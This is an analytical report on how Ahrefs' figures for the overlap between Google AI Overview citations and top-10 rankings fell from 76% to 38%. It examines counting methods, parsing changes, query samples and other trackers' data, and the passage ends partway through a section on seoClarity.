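# The Ahrefs finding that 38% of pages cited in Google's AI Overviews rank in the top 10

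## Rankings, AI Overviews and ways to count their overlap

On 2 March 2026 Ahrefs, a company that sells data about web search, reported that 38% of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews also ranked in the top 10 results for the same query. Its July 2025 study had put the share at 76%. An AI Overview is a summary, written by an AI model, that Google shows above or among its search results for some queries, with links to web pages as sources. Website owners have long paid for help in reaching the top 10, and the Ahrefs figures are relevant to whether ranking there also gets a page cited in the summary. Their meaning depends on what one counts, because a single results page can yield very different percentages.

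### The results page and its first ten places

The oldest part of Google's results page is a list of links. Each link shows a web page's title, its site's name and address, and a snippet, which is a short description or extract. In its guide to the parts of the page, Google calls such an entry a text result, formerly a "plain blue link". According to a Google statement in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Gives Official Names Of Some Search Features With Visual Elements Gallery*, the links were also once called "10 blue links" and date to 1995, when the search engine was called Backrub.

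Organic results are the links that Google's software orders without taking payment for placement. A page's organic rank is its position in that list, counted from the top. The rank applies to one query at one moment and can vary with the searcher's location and device, so researchers who want comparable ranks hold those conditions fixed. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, for instance, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) collected ordinary results and AI Overviews together, always as if from a mobile phone in Newark, New Jersey.

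Google also shows other features around the organic results. Advertisements are labeled "Sponsored". Image and video results point to media on web pages, and a "People also ask" box lists related questions that expand when the user taps them. A featured snippet puts the description of a page before its link, the reverse of the usual order. These features take up space but don't count toward organic rank, so the page that ranks first can appear far down the screen.

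The number ten comes from the first page of results, which traditionally listed ten. Grossman and colleagues found an average of 8.75 ordinary results on the first page, which means that for many queries the tenth ordinary result falls on the second page. Earlier research they cite found that more than 97% of all clicks go to the first page. Websites that depend on advertising or sales need visitors, and a page ranked fifteenth gets very few from Google. Consultants and software firms therefore sell search engine optimization, which is meant to help websites rank higher. Some companies now sell a counterpart for AI answers, called generative engine optimization, though researchers dispute how well it works.

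### What an AI Overview shows, and to how many people

Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes an overview as a snapshot of key information with links to read more. Google shows one when its systems determine that a generated answer would be especially helpful. Users cannot turn the feature off, but after searching they can choose the "Web" filter, which shows only text links.

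The overview's citations are its links to sources, and readers don't see all of them at first. Google cuts long overviews short, so readers must click "Show more" to see the rest of the text and any links in it. Google also groups some links behind an icon. Since February 2026, Search Engine Roundtable reported, desktop users who hover over a group see its links in a pop-up. A program that records citations may miss some if it saves the page without expanding the overview and the link groups.

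An overview typically has about as many citations as the first page has organic results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 overviews in March and April 2026 and found a median of eight citations, with a range from one to 32. Grossman and colleagues found an average of 9.24 in December 2025. The cited pages need not be the ones on the first page of results. Google tells website owners that an AI Overview may draw on several related searches as well as the user's query, a technique called query fan-out, which lets it display a wider set of links than a classic search would. Some gap between citations and rankings is therefore part of the design, but its size is an open question.

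AI Overviews reach over 2.5 billion people a month, according to the latest official count, which Google's chief executive gave in May 2026 (Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*). He also put AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, above one billion. The AI Overviews figure reflects exposure more than choice, since anyone who searches may see an overview without asking for one. AI Overviews have also become harder to separate from AI Mode, because Google recently joined the two into one search experience, as Pichai (2026) said in July 2026 in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

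The share of queries that bring up an overview is much harder to pin down because it depends heavily on the sample of queries. Xu and colleagues used searches that were trending in the United States, half of them about sports, and got an overview for only 13.7%. In that sample, the share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for all others. Grossman and colleagues got an overview for 51.5% of 5,000 queries that they consider representative of real users. Their figure was 94.6% for complex questions from the forum site Reddit and 17.4% for product keywords from Amazon.

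Commercial counts fall near the middle of this range. BrightEdge's *AI Overviews at the One-Year Mark* reported overviews on about 48% of the queries BrightEdge tracked in February 2026, up from about 31% a year earlier. It also reported that the average overview was about 1,200 pixels tall, compared with about 900 pixels for a standard desktop screen, so users had to scroll to see the first organic result.

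A fair estimate for early 2026 is that half of all queries show an AI Overview, though this may already be too low for some kinds of search. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) tracked searches for brand names daily. The share with Overviews was about 27% for most of that month, jumped to 90.5% on 27 September, and stayed above 80% afterwards. Such an abrupt change suggests that Google altered a setting, and it would shift any average that includes many brand names.

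### What trackers do

Ahrefs, BrightEdge and DemandSphere are trackers, companies that collect large numbers of results pages and sell data on which sites rank and which are cited. A tracker's software repeatedly submits a long list of queries to Google. For each results page, it records the web address at each rank, which result features appear, whether there is an AI Overview and which pages the overview cites.

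For their academic study, Xu and colleagues built a crawler that opened a fresh browser without cookies for each query, so that search history could not affect the results. It typed the query one character at a time, with irregular pauses, to look less like a robot. It then searched the page for the "AI Overview" label, clicked "Show more" and saved the text, the citations and every other link on the first page. In another academic study, Grossman and colleagues used SerpAPI, a service that runs Google searches on request and returns the results as data.

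Customers of a tracker want to know where their own and their competitors' pages stand and how both change. DemandSphere lists daily rank tracking, keyword research and competitor analysis among its products, along with newer ones that track citations in AI answers. Google's free Search Console shows website owners how their own sites perform in search, and it now breaks out clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*. Trackers also cover the rest of the results page, including rival sites and citations of other sites.

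Trackers also publish studies from their data, and the Ahrefs finding comes from one of them. These studies are large and come out quickly, but they also advertise the product and use a list of queries that the company picked. The frequency of AI Overviews varies widely between kinds of query, so there is little reason to expect the overlap with rankings to stay constant across lists.

### Five figures from one page

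An invented example shows how much the method of counting matters. Suppose someone asks Google how to descale a kettle. The AI Overview cites eight pages, each from a different website. Ten organic results appear below it, also each from a different website. Three of the cited pages are among the ten results: the first citation ranks second, the third ranks fifth and the sixth ranks ninth. The fourth and seventh citations come from websites that rank in the top 10 with a different page. For example, one could be a manufacturer whose care guide Google cites while its product page ranks. The remaining three citations come from websites that do not rank in the top 10.

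| Measure (invented example) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10 overlap | 3 of 8 citations | 38% |
| Overlap of the first three citations | 2 of 3 citations | 67% |
| Domain overlap | 5 of 8 citations | 63% |
| Share of ranked pages that are cited | 3 of 10 results | 30% |
| Jaccard similarity | 3 of 15 different pages | 0.20 |

All five figures are correct. Top-10 overlap is the share of an overview's citations whose exact page ranks in the first ten results for the same query. Ahrefs uses this measure in its headline, and the example is built to give the same 38%.

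Counting only the first three citations nearly doubles the share of cited pages that rank in the top 10. This happens when pages that rank well appear near the front of the citation list. Counting only the immediately visible citations can therefore give a very different result from counting all of them, even for the same overview.

Domain overlap is more lenient because it counts a citation as a match if any page from the same website ranks. For the same citations and results, it can never be lower than top-10 overlap. It is arguably the more useful number for a manufacturer that cares only whether its brand appears. It is less meaningful for very large sites such as YouTube, which was the most frequently cited site in the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected. If one person's video ranks and Google cites a stranger's, domain overlap still counts a match.

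The share of ranked pages that are cited gives a rough estimate, here 30%, of the chance that a page in the top 10 is also cited. It is easy to confuse with top-10 overlap, which is the share of citations that come from the top 10, but the two measures diverge as overviews cite more pages. Take an overview with 32 citations, the most that Xu and colleagues found. Even if it cited all ten ranked pages, its top-10 overlap would be only 10/32, or 31%, while the share of ranked pages cited would be 100%. Top-10 overlap can therefore fall just because overviews cite more pages, even if ranked pages are cited as often as before.

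Jaccard similarity, common in academic work, treats the two lists alike. If *C* is the set of cited pages and *R* the set of ranked pages, it is the number of pages in both divided by the number of different pages in either:

J = |C ∩ R| / |C ∪ R|

The Jaccard similarity in the example is 3 / (8 + 10 − 3), or 0.20. It ranges from 0, for lists with nothing in common, to 1, for identical lists, and looks low to readers used to percentages of one list. Two lists of ten pages that share five have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33, even though half of each list appears in the other. Comparing a university's Jaccard figure directly with a tracker's top-10 overlap would therefore exaggerate any disagreement between them.

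Grossman and colleagues add rank-biased overlap, which, unlike the other five measures, uses the full order of both lists. It compares the first result in each list, then the top two, the top three and so on, and averages the agreement at each depth, giving less weight to greater depths. At their setting of 0.9, each depth has nine tenths the weight of the one before, so agreement near the top raises the score most.

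A study of thousands of overviews can either pool all their citations or average the overviews' percentages. Suppose a second invented overview cites just two pages, both in the top 10. Pooling its citations with those of the first gives 5 matches out of 10, or 50%. Averaging the two percentages, 37.5% and 100%, gives 69%, because the short overview counts as much as the long one.

The list of ranked pages can also vary. Xu and colleagues saved every link anywhere on the first page, roughly 32 per page, while Grossman and colleagues counted 8.75 results. A cited page is far more likely to match something in a list of 32, so "ranks on the first page" can be a much looser test than "ranks in the top 10".

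## What Ahrefs measured in July 2025 and March 2026

The 76% figure comes from Ahrefs' *76% of AI Overview Citations Pull From the Top 10* (2025), a blog post of 21 July 2025 by Louise Linehan, a content marketer at the company, and the data scientist Xibeijia Guan. They also produced the follow-up, Ahrefs' *38% of AI Overview Citations Pull From The Top 10* (2026). Both studies measured top-10 overlap, but in 2026 Linehan and Guan used far more citations per overview and explained for the first time what counted as a rank.

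### July 2025: up to three citations per overview

The July study covered 1.9 million citations from 1 million AI Overviews. According to Ong's companion post on the same data, *Does Ranking Higher on Google Mean You'll Get Cited in AI Overviews?*, Ahrefs took one million keywords (search queries) that had triggered an AI Overview and extracted only the three most visible links from each overview.

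Three links from each of a million overviews would make 3 million citations, not 1.9 million, so many overviews must have had only one or two links on record. If every overview had at least one, more than half had fewer than three. Ahrefs did not explain why there were so few.

Of the cited pages, 76.1% ranked in the top 10 for the query, 9.5% ranked between 11 and 100, and 14.4% did not rank in the top 100. Pages cited earlier in the list tended to rank higher, with a median rank of 2 for the first citation, 4 for the second and 5 for the third. (One chart's description gives 8 for the third citation, but the text and table give 5.) Ahrefs did not say whether these medians include the pages outside the top 100, which have no exact rank.

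Ong used the data to estimate how often Google cites a page that ranks well. The page ranked first was among the top three citations only about half the time, or "a coin flip at best". Its chance of being cited anywhere in the list was probably higher, because Google may also have cited it below the top three, which the study did not check. Ong also reported Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between ranking in the top 10 and appearing among the first three citations was 0.347, which Ong considered moderate. The correlation between a cited page's rank and its place in the citation list was 0.445.

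Linehan concluded in July that citations were "still largely driven by traditional search success" and that the usual search engine optimization mattered as much as before. Three weeks later, Linehan (2025) put this more strongly in *Only 12% of AI Cited URLs Rank in Google's Top 10*. Ahrefs had given 15,000 long queries to the chat assistants ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, and on average only 12% of the links they cited ranked in Google's top 10 for the same query. The 76% figure for AI Overviews was much higher, and Linehan described AI Overviews as an extension of traditional search that mostly reflected the ranked results.

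### March 2026: every citation and two ways to count rank

For the March study, Linehan and Guan used 863,000 results pages and 4 million cited URLs from Brand Radar, an Ahrefs product that stores AI answers so companies can see where they appear in them. The study covered more than twice as many citations as the July one but fewer results pages, so Linehan's description of it as over double the previous analysis is true only of the citations. Each page had about 4.6 citations on average, compared with 1.9 in July.

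Linehan did not mention a limit of three citations this time, so Ahrefs presumably counted every citation its software found. Even so, 4.6 is half the average Grossman and colleagues found. The queries may have produced shorter overviews, or the software may still have missed citations.

Ahrefs counted ranks in two ways. In the all-blocks count, every block on the results page took up a position, including ads, featured snippets, "People also ask" boxes, video packs and organic results. A cited page was in the top 10 if it appeared in any of the first ten blocks. In the organic-only count, Ahrefs counted only the ordinary links.

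| Position of the cited page | July 2025, first three citations | March 2026, all blocks | March 2026, organic results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 76.1% | 37.9% | 37.1% |
| 11–100 | 9.5% | 31.2% | 26.2% |
| Outside the top 100 | 14.4% | 31.0% | 36.7% |

The headline figure of 38% comes from the all-blocks count, although "ranking in the top 10" normally refers to organic results, for which the figure is 37%. The two figures are close only because two effects nearly cancel out.

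If four of the first ten blocks are result features, only six are organic results. The organic result ranked seventh is then outside the top 10 when all blocks are counted, but inside it when only organic results are counted. Ignoring the features therefore raises the overlap for pages like this one. It lowers the overlap for pages that appear only in a feature, such as a video in a video pack, because they no longer have a position.

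In the bottom row of the table, excluding the features raises the share of citations outside the top 100 from 31.0% to 36.7%. Removing the features can only move organic results up, so the rise must come from cited pages that appeared in a feature but not among the first 100 organic results. These feature-only pages account for at least 5.7% of all citations, or roughly 230,000 links. Linehan also concluded that Google sometimes cites pages that appear in result features but not in the regular results. A tool that tracks only organic rank would class these pages as not ranking, even though Google shows them for the query.

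### YouTube's share of the citations

Among the cited pages outside the top 100, 18.2% were on YouTube. Linehan added that those YouTube pages made up 5.6% of all citations in the study, which is the product of two figures already given:

0.182 × 31.0% = 5.6%

The 31.0% comes from the count of all blocks, so the 5.6% consists of YouTube links that Ahrefs did not find anywhere in the first 100 blocks, whether as organic results or in a video pack or other feature. Using the organic-only figure of 36.7% would give 6.7%.

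YouTube's total share is larger, because Google also cites YouTube videos that do rank. Linehan did not give that total. If YouTube supplied a hypothetical 5% of the citations that were within the first 100 blocks, its total share would be about 9%.

Some coverage missed this. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overview Citations From Top-Ranking Pages Drop Sharply* presented 5.6% as YouTube's share of all AI Overview citations in the dataset, and Osayande's *Only 38% of Google AI Overview Citations Come From Top 10 Pages* likewise put YouTube's share at nearly 6% overall.

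Linehan also reported, from Brand Radar's wider data, that YouTube was the most cited site in AI Overviews and had grown 34% in six months. She did not say whether the 34% was growth in the number of YouTube's citations or in its share of all citations.

### What Ahrefs concluded and what it left out

Linehan concluded in March that Google was taking far fewer pages straight from the results for the user's own query than it had in July. She suggested, more tentatively, that this was because query fan-out was playing a bigger role, perhaps due to Google's Gemini 3 model, which has powered AI Overviews since January 2026. But Ahrefs had found little support for the fan-out explanation in its own test in July.

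Linehan concluded that ranking for the user's exact query is "no longer a guarantee of visibility". According to Ahrefs' own data, it was not a guarantee in 2025 either, when the page ranked first had about an even chance of being among the top three citations. The 38% cannot show how that chance has changed, because it is the share of cited pages that rank in the top 10. Linehan opened the March post by asking how often Google cites the pages that rank. An updated version of Ong's estimate would have answered that question directly, but the March post does not include one.

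Linehan disclosed near the start that Ahrefs had improved its parsing since July, so the software that picks out citations from a saved results page could find more of them. She did not say how many citations the old version had missed, or whether they tended to rank lower than the ones it caught. She also did not mention the change again when she compared 38% with 76%, though it bears on whether the two figures are comparable. Bek's *Ahrefs Changelog* lists product changes by date, but it has no entries between 17 December 2025 and 1 April 2026 and does not help date the parsing change.

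Ahrefs did not state in either post when it collected the data, which countries and devices the searches came from, or how it chose the keywords. Its general documentation fills some of the gaps for March. Bek's *Ahrefs Brand Radar Methodology* puts the product's volume at about 282 million AI Overview queries a month. The mix of countries and languages follows Ahrefs' keyword database, and coverage is strongest in English. The 863,000 keywords in the study are about 0.3% of that monthly volume. A random sample of this size would represent the database very well, but Ahrefs may have chosen the keywords another way, such as by popularity.

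The keywords were also probably short. Ahrefs' *Free Google AI Overviews Tracker* describes the original AI Overview index in Brand Radar as a collection of short keywords, and according to Bek, the company did not add an index for longer questions until 22 May 2026. The 38% figure may therefore not hold for the long, detailed questions some people now type into Google.

The missing dates are a particular problem for Linehan's explanation. Gemini 3 arrived in January and the post appeared on 2 March, but Ahrefs updates its AI Overview records continuously, so the dataset could include overviews from before the switch, which Gemini 3 can't have influenced. Day-to-day changes in citations are a smaller problem. *How Stable Are AI Citations?* (Makosiewicz and Guan, 2026) tracked 37,500 citations across ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Google, and found that half disappeared the next day, though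 most later came back. This makes a single check of a single query unreliable, but over millions of citations these changes should largely average out.

Ahrefs has given these details for other studies. In August 2025, Linehan published four of the queries used for the chat assistant data and said the company had collected that data in early July.

### Ahrefs' commercial interest

The March post promotes Brand Radar, the Ahrefs product that supplied its data. Brand Radar costs $398 a month for a choice of AI platforms or $699 for all of them. Linehan recommended it for reviewing citations, and she also recommended the company's keyword research tool and its writing aid, AI Content Helper. She presented one feature of AI Content Helper, which lets customers compare their text with competitors outside the top 10, as a response to the study's findings. She also listed three tools from other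 companies for simulating query fan-out.

The July post ended with a similar recommendation, although its finding was nearly the opposite. It reported a high overlap and advised readers to monitor both their rankings and their citations, with an Ahrefs product for each. Ahrefs sells both kinds of tracking, so it has no obvious reason to prefer 38% to 76%. But it does have a reason to publicize a dramatic change, because customers who believe the rules have shifted are more likely to pay for new data. Ahrefs's page description for search engines says the share is "down from 76% a year ago", although the July post was only seven months old.

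### How the press reported the fall

Search Engine Journal, a trade news site, put the sharp drop in its headline but warned in the article that the two datasets were "not directly comparable". Its reporter, Matt G. Southern, wrote that some of the drop could reflect better detection of citations rather than a change in how Google selects sources, which is a sound inference from the remark about parsing. He also wrote that Ahrefs attributed the gap partly to its improved parsing, which is less accurate. Linehan mentioned the improvement only as background to the update, and the one cause she proposed was a change at Google.

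Osayande repeated the warning in a sponsored article on the marketing site DesignRush, produced in partnership with the agency eSEOspace. The article attributes the warning to Ahrefs, which had made the comparison without any such caution. The article also calls the change a "sharp drop" well before it mentions comparability, and quotes the agency's founder on why brands should respond by building authority across whole topics.

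## Whether the two percentages can be compared

Ahrefs counted more citations per AI Overview in March 2026 than in July 2025. The first citations tend to rank best, so counting more citations could by itself have lowered the share that rank in the top 10. The fall from 76% to 38% could therefore reflect a change in the pages Google cites, Ahrefs counting further down similar lists, or both. Ahrefs' published totals allow a rough test.

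### Citations per overview

The figures below are the average number of citations per overview, 1.9 in July and 4.6 in March, multiplied by the percentages that Ahrefs published. The inputs are rounded, so the second decimal place is uncertain.

| Position of the cited page | July 2025, citations per overview | March 2026, citations per overview (all blocks) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 1.45 | 1.76 | 1.2 times |
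| 11–100 | 0.18 | 1.45 | 8 times |
| Outside the top 100 | 0.27 | 1.44 | 5 times |
| All | 1.9 | 4.6 | 2.4 times |

The share of citations from the top 10 halved between July and March, but the number of top-10 citations per overview rose slightly. Other citations grew from about 0.45 per overview to about 2.9. Even if the "4 million" citations were really 3.5 million, the March average for the top 10 would be 1.54, still higher than in July. YouTube pages outside the top 100 received about 0.26 citations per overview in March, nearly as many as pages outside the top 100 from all websites received in July.

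The true number of top-10 pages cited per overview may have fallen even though the recorded number rose. The July average of 1.45 is a minimum, because Ahrefs ignored every citation after the third. If Google cited a page ranked fourth as its sixth source, that citation would be missing from the July data but could be in the March data.

Much of the growth from 1.9 to 4.6 probably comes from Ahrefs' software recording citations more fully. Linehan's late 2025 article, *AI Overviews Change Every 2 Days (But Never Change Their Mind)*, reported that 45.5% of an overview's citations changed from one check to the next, which she equated with about one link. That implies a list of about 2.2 links. Grossman and colleagues found an average about four times as high in December 2025, so Ahrefs was probably still missing most citations around that time, though the two samples had different queries.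 In one of Linehan's examples, two overviews for "renter's insurance" were captured a week apart, and the first had three citations while the second had twelve. Google may have changed the overview, or Ahrefs may have recorded it more fully the second time.

The March count may also be incomplete. For *What It Takes To Rank In Google's AI Overviews in 2026* (2026), the marketing agency Seer Interactive collected 7,225 overviews between 7 and 13 May 2026 and found a mean of 11.4 sources per overview, more than twice Ahrefs' 4.6. If the true average in Ahrefs' sample were also 11.4, and only 11% of the citations Ahrefs missed were in the top 10, a complete count would give a top-10 overlap of about 22% instead of 38%.

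### Two ways to get from 76% to 38%

One can split the 4.6 citations in March into the first 1.9, as many as Ahrefs recorded in July, and the other 2.7. If *a* is the top-10 overlap of the first group and *b* that of the second, then

1.9*a* + 2.7*b* = 1.76

Ahrefs published neither *a* nor *b*, but each possible value of one fixes the other.

| Assumed overlap of the other 2.7 citations | Implied overlap of the first 1.9 citations |
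|---|---|
| 11% | 76% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 38% | 38% |

In the first row, the citations at the front of the list still have a 76% overlap with the top 10, as in July, and contribute 1.45 top-10 pages per overview. The other 2.7 citations contribute the remaining 0.31 of the 1.76 total, an overlap of about 11%. In that case, counting more citations would explain the whole fall.

In the 30% row, the other citations contribute 0.82 top-10 pages, which leaves 0.94 for the first 1.9 citations. The share of those first citations that rank in the top 10 must then have dropped from 76% to about 49%. That would be a real and large change in what Google cites most prominently, though smaller than the headline drop to 38%.

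The 11% dividing line, above which at least some of the fall is real, is approximate. It would be about 4% if the March total were 3.5 million citations and about 16% if it were 4.5 million.

The median rank in July was 2 for the first citation and 5 for the third, which suggests that the true value is above the line. According to a chart description in Ahrefs' post, the middle half of the first citations ranked between 1 and 4, and ranks were more spread out for the second and third. Later citations should therefore match the top 10 less often than early ones.

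But the decline looks gradual. With a median of 5, at least half of the third citations ranked in the top 5. If Ahrefs left unranked pages out of the medians, and third citations were unranked as often as the average, that minimum would be nearer 43%. One chart description gives a median of 8, which would lead to the same minimum for the top 10. An average of 11% for the added citations would therefore mean a sudden drop just after the third. The drop would be less surprising if the added citations were of another kind, such as links that appear only when the reader expands the overview. According to Ahrefs' guide to ranking in AI Overviews, the company's "top cited URL" is visible on a desktop screen without any interaction, which suggests that some of the other citations are not.

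Suppose instead that 40% of the citations Ahrefs did not count in July ranked in the top 10. If Ahrefs had counted 4.6 citations per overview then, it would have reported about 55%, and the comparable fall would be 17 percentage points, less than half of the published 38 points. The 40% is a guess, but it fits a gradual decline better than 11% does. Most likely, counting more citations caused much of the fall, and Google's choices also changed somewhat.

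Counting more citations made less difference in another Ahrefs study. *Are AI Mode and AI Overviews Just Different Versions* (2025) used US data from September 2025 to compare the pages that Google's two AI features cited for the same queries. The overlap was 16.3% for the first three citations and 13.7% for all of them. Counting all the citations lowered the overlap by about a sixth, whereas the overlap with rankings halved between the two ranking studies. The comparison is loose, because this study compared AI answers with each other and not with rankings, and Ahrefs may not yet have been recording all the citations.

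The percentage of the first three citations in the March data that rank in the top 10 would settle the matter. Ahrefs had the order of citations in July, when it published ranks for each place in the list. According to Bek, it added the average position of a citation to a Brand Radar report in April 2026. If the March records include the order of citations, Ahrefs could repeat the July count without collecting new data.

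### Different queries

Even a matching count would compare different sets of queries. Ahrefs did not report how many keywords the two studies had in common.

The sample also mattered a great deal in Seer Interactive's data. AI Overviews appeared for 85% of its 8,500 keywords, which included many definitions, how-to questions and comparisons. Weighting each keyword by search volume reduced the figure to 16%, because the most popular keywords, such as "amazon" and "youtube", rarely produced an overview. An earlier Ahrefs study, by contrast, found that overviews were more common than normal for queries with high search volumes. They were also more common for long and informational queries, and less common for local queries and brand names.

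If Google started to show overviews for new kinds of query, the average overlap could fall even if it stayed the same for the old kinds. But the new kinds would have to be very common to explain the whole fall. If the old kinds still had an overlap of 76%, new kinds with no overlap at all would need to account for half of all citations in March to bring the average down to 38%. If the new kinds had an overlap of 30%, they would need to account for more than four fifths.

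It is also unclear whether overviews became more common between the two studies. BrightEdge reported growth over the year to February 2026, but DesignRush's *SEO Roundup* put the share of queries with an overview at under 16% in November 2025, down from over 25% in July. Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Have Doubled (25M AIOs Analyzed)* found 57% more overviews in the month after Google's March 2025 update to its ranking system than in the month before. That burst of growth was over by mid-April, three months before the July post, so it came too early to affect the comparison.

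The mix of queries can change even if the total does not. Ahrefs' *What Triggers AI Overviews?* found overviews for 21% of keywords in a database of 146 million results pages, and that share varied widely between categories. Neither overlap study broke its results down by category, so readers cannot adjust the July average to match the March mix.

### Blocks and organic results

The difference between counting blocks and counting organic results matters much less. Ahrefs did not say in the July post which it had counted, but in a list of statistics it describes the 76% as pages in the "top 10 organic results". The closest match in March is therefore the organic-only figure of 37.1%, rather than the headline figure of 37.9%. Using 37.1% lowers the dividing line in the scenarios from about 11% to 10%.

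The two opposite effects of counting result features nearly canceled out in March, leaving a net effect of less than one percentage point. They may not have canceled out in July, but it is hard to imagine a net effect that month large enough to explain a drop of 38 points.

### The end of 100-result pages

Google also removed a search option between the two studies. Until September 2025, anyone could add "&num=100" to the address of a results page to get 100 results on one page instead of about ten. Trackers relied on this to check rankings, and now have to load about ten pages to get the same list.

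Reports of trouble began around 10 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Modifies Search Results Parameter, Affecting SEO Tools*. Two days later, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Tests Dropping 100 Search Results Parameter* (2025) reported that the option worked about half the time, sometimes depending on whether the user had signed in. On 20 September, Whitey (2025), a member of the forum WebmasterWorld, quoted Google's only explanation, that the option was "not something that we formally support", and added that most rank trackers were settling on the top 20 results.

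The change affected Ahrefs. In *An update on recent Google changes to SERP monitoring* (2025), first published on 18 September, Ahrefs warned customers that it would be able to check fewer results beyond the first page. The next day, the company wrote in a post quoted by Stan Ventures that rankings beyond the top 10 would "show inconsistencies". On 3 October, it reported that Google was closing further ways to get more than ten results.

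Access then returned in stages. On 8 October, Ahrefs offered the top 100 results to its largest customers in Rank Tracker, its tool for following chosen keywords. On 29 October it began restoring up to 100 results per query across its tools. By 14 November it was requesting the top 100 for every keyword in Rank Tracker, although a small percentage of queries still returned fewer.

This could distort the lower rows of the Ahrefs results. If a tracker has only the first 20 results for a query, a cited page that ranks 45th would be counted in the row for pages outside the top 100 instead of the 11–100 row. Most of the problem was over by March 2026, but Ahrefs did not date its data, so the sample could include results pages from the autumn.

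The published figures show little sign of such a distortion. In July, 40% of the citations outside the top 10 ranked between 11 and 100. In March, the share was 42% on the organic-only count. A widespread loss of deeper results should have lowered that share, unless some other change hid the effect.

The top-10 figure is even safer, because Google continued to show the first page. Pages ranked ninth or tenth sometimes fall on the second page, though, and a tracker that saved only the first would miss them. That might slightly lower the organic-only overlap, but it can't explain a fall by half.

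### What Ahrefs has said since

Ahrefs has continued to present the fall as a change at Google. It edited both the March and July posts on 31 May 2026 without adding a warning about comparing their figures. The edited July post does not mention the March figure, so a reader who finds only that post still reads that 76% of citations come from the top 10.

Ahrefs' *9 AI Search Myths, Debunked by 15 Million Data Points*, a sponsored article published in Search Engine Journal on 18 August 2026, repeats the comparison with fewer caveats. It gives the share as about 38%, "down from ~76% a year earlier", without mentioning the improved parsing. It also states as fact that Google has put more emphasis on query fan-out. In March, Linehan had offered this only as a possibility, and Search Engine Journal had noted that Google had not confirmed any specific change to fan-out.

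The March data support the idea that pages on the first page of results are more likely to be cited, although Ahrefs uses the 38% to reject it in the same article. On the organic-only count, an average overview cited 1.72 pages from the top 10, or about 17% of those ten places, and 1.21 pages from positions 11 to 100, or about 1.3% of those 90. A page in the top 10 was therefore about 13 times as likely to be cited as one ranked lower in the top 100. It would still be about five times as likely even if every citation that Ahrefs placed outside the top 100 belonged in positions 11 to 100.

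## What other commercial trackers found

Other trackers' headline figures for top-10 overlap in 2025 range from about 17% to 32%, far below the 76% that Ahrefs published that July. No tracker has published the same measure for both July 2025 and March 2026, so the fall to 38% cannot be checked directly. The other companies' data do help show how much the result depends on counting only the most visible citations, and what happened when Google switched AI Overviews to the Gemini 3 model in January 2026.

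### BrightEdge's flat series

Every week, BrightEdge checks how many of the sources cited in AI Overviews also rank for the same query, using its own set of tracked keywords. From February to July 2025, the monthly share of sources that ranked in the top 10 stayed between 16.1% and 16.9%, while the share that ranked anywhere in the top 100 rose from 48.7% to 53.1%. The July Ahrefs study found that 86% ranked in the top 100.

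The two companies also disagree about how high the cited pages ranked. Of the cited pages in the top 100, 89% were in the top 10 according to Ahrefs, but only 31% according to BrightEdge.

Ahrefs' limit of three citations probably explains only part of the gap. Ahrefs recorded about 1.45 top-10 pages per overview in July. If the full lists averaged nine citations, and none of the citations that Ahrefs ignored ranked in the top 10, a full count would give 1.45/9, or 16%, which is almost exactly BrightEdge's figure. But some of the ignored citations surely did rank in the top 10, so the companies' keywords or their ways of matching pages probably differed too. BrightEdge does not say whether it matches exact pages or whole websites, but matching websites could not explain such a low figure.

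BrightEdge's monthly overlap table ends in July 2025, the month Ahrefs published its 76% figure, so it can't show what happened afterwards. People now cite the 17% figure as a result for 2026, partly because BrightEdge presents it that way. The company published it on 12 February 2026, alongside data on the frequency and size of overviews that runs to that month. The slides for the same research, *AI Overviews*, describe the overlap as stable at about 17%, and a BrightEdge sales page attributes the figure to research from February 2026.

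BrightEdge's *AI Overview Citations Now 54% from Organic Rankings*, published on 18 September 2025, also reported that 54.5% of citations ranked somewhere in the organic results, up from 32.3% in May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews. Most of the growth came from pages ranked between 21 and 100, and the same post puts the top-10 share at only 16.7%. Comparing the 54.5% with Ahrefs' 38% would wrongly suggest a drop, because the Ahrefs figure counts only pages in the top 10.

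BrightEdge's February post also compares the top-10 overlap in nine industries a year apart, and it rose in most of them. It went from 5.7% to 17.7% in travel, from 2.9% to 13.4% in e-commerce and from 7.6% to 11.3% in finance. Education had the largest fall, from 26.9% to 23.1%, while healthcare stayed at 24%. The simple average of the nine industries rose from 13.5% to 18.0%, whereas Ahrefs found a fall.

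These snapshots are dated only "last year" and "today". Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overview-organic ranking overlap drops after core update* reported older BrightEdge figures that provide a partial check. They compare the overlap before and after Google's March 2025 core update, a broad revision of the ranking system.

| Industry | "Last year" | Before March 2025 update | After March 2025 update | "Today" |
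|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 5.7% | 12.9% | 19.5% | 17.7% |
| Entertainment | 3.2% | 8.8% | 13.7% | 18.5% |
| Restaurants | 5.1% | 9.5% | 14.1% | 9.3% |

If "last year" means February 2025, the percentages in the first two columns should be close, but those in the second are about twice as high. The "last year" snapshot may be older than that, or the keywords may have changed. Either way, much of the rise seems to have happened by spring 2025, before the period this report covers. From spring 2025 to "today", overlap fell slightly for travel, fell by a third for restaurants and rose for entertainment.

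The e-commerce figures also conflict. In the September post, the share of e-commerce citations that rank anywhere barely changed, from about 22% in May 2024 to 23% in September 2025. The February post implies 7% "last year" and 38% "today". Contradictions this large make the snapshots weak evidence of any change after July 2025. The snapshots were also published 16 days after the switch to Gemini 3, so even if the "today" figures are accurate, they might mostly describe the older model.

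### seoClarity's decline before Gemini 3

Another tracker, seoClarity, found signs of a real decline in 2025. It compared AI Overview citations with the first 20 organic results for 362,000 US desktop queries that all showed an Overview on 12 October 2025. It reported a top-10 overlap of 32%. The page ranked first was cited 43% of the time, and the page ranked twentieth was cited 7% of the time.

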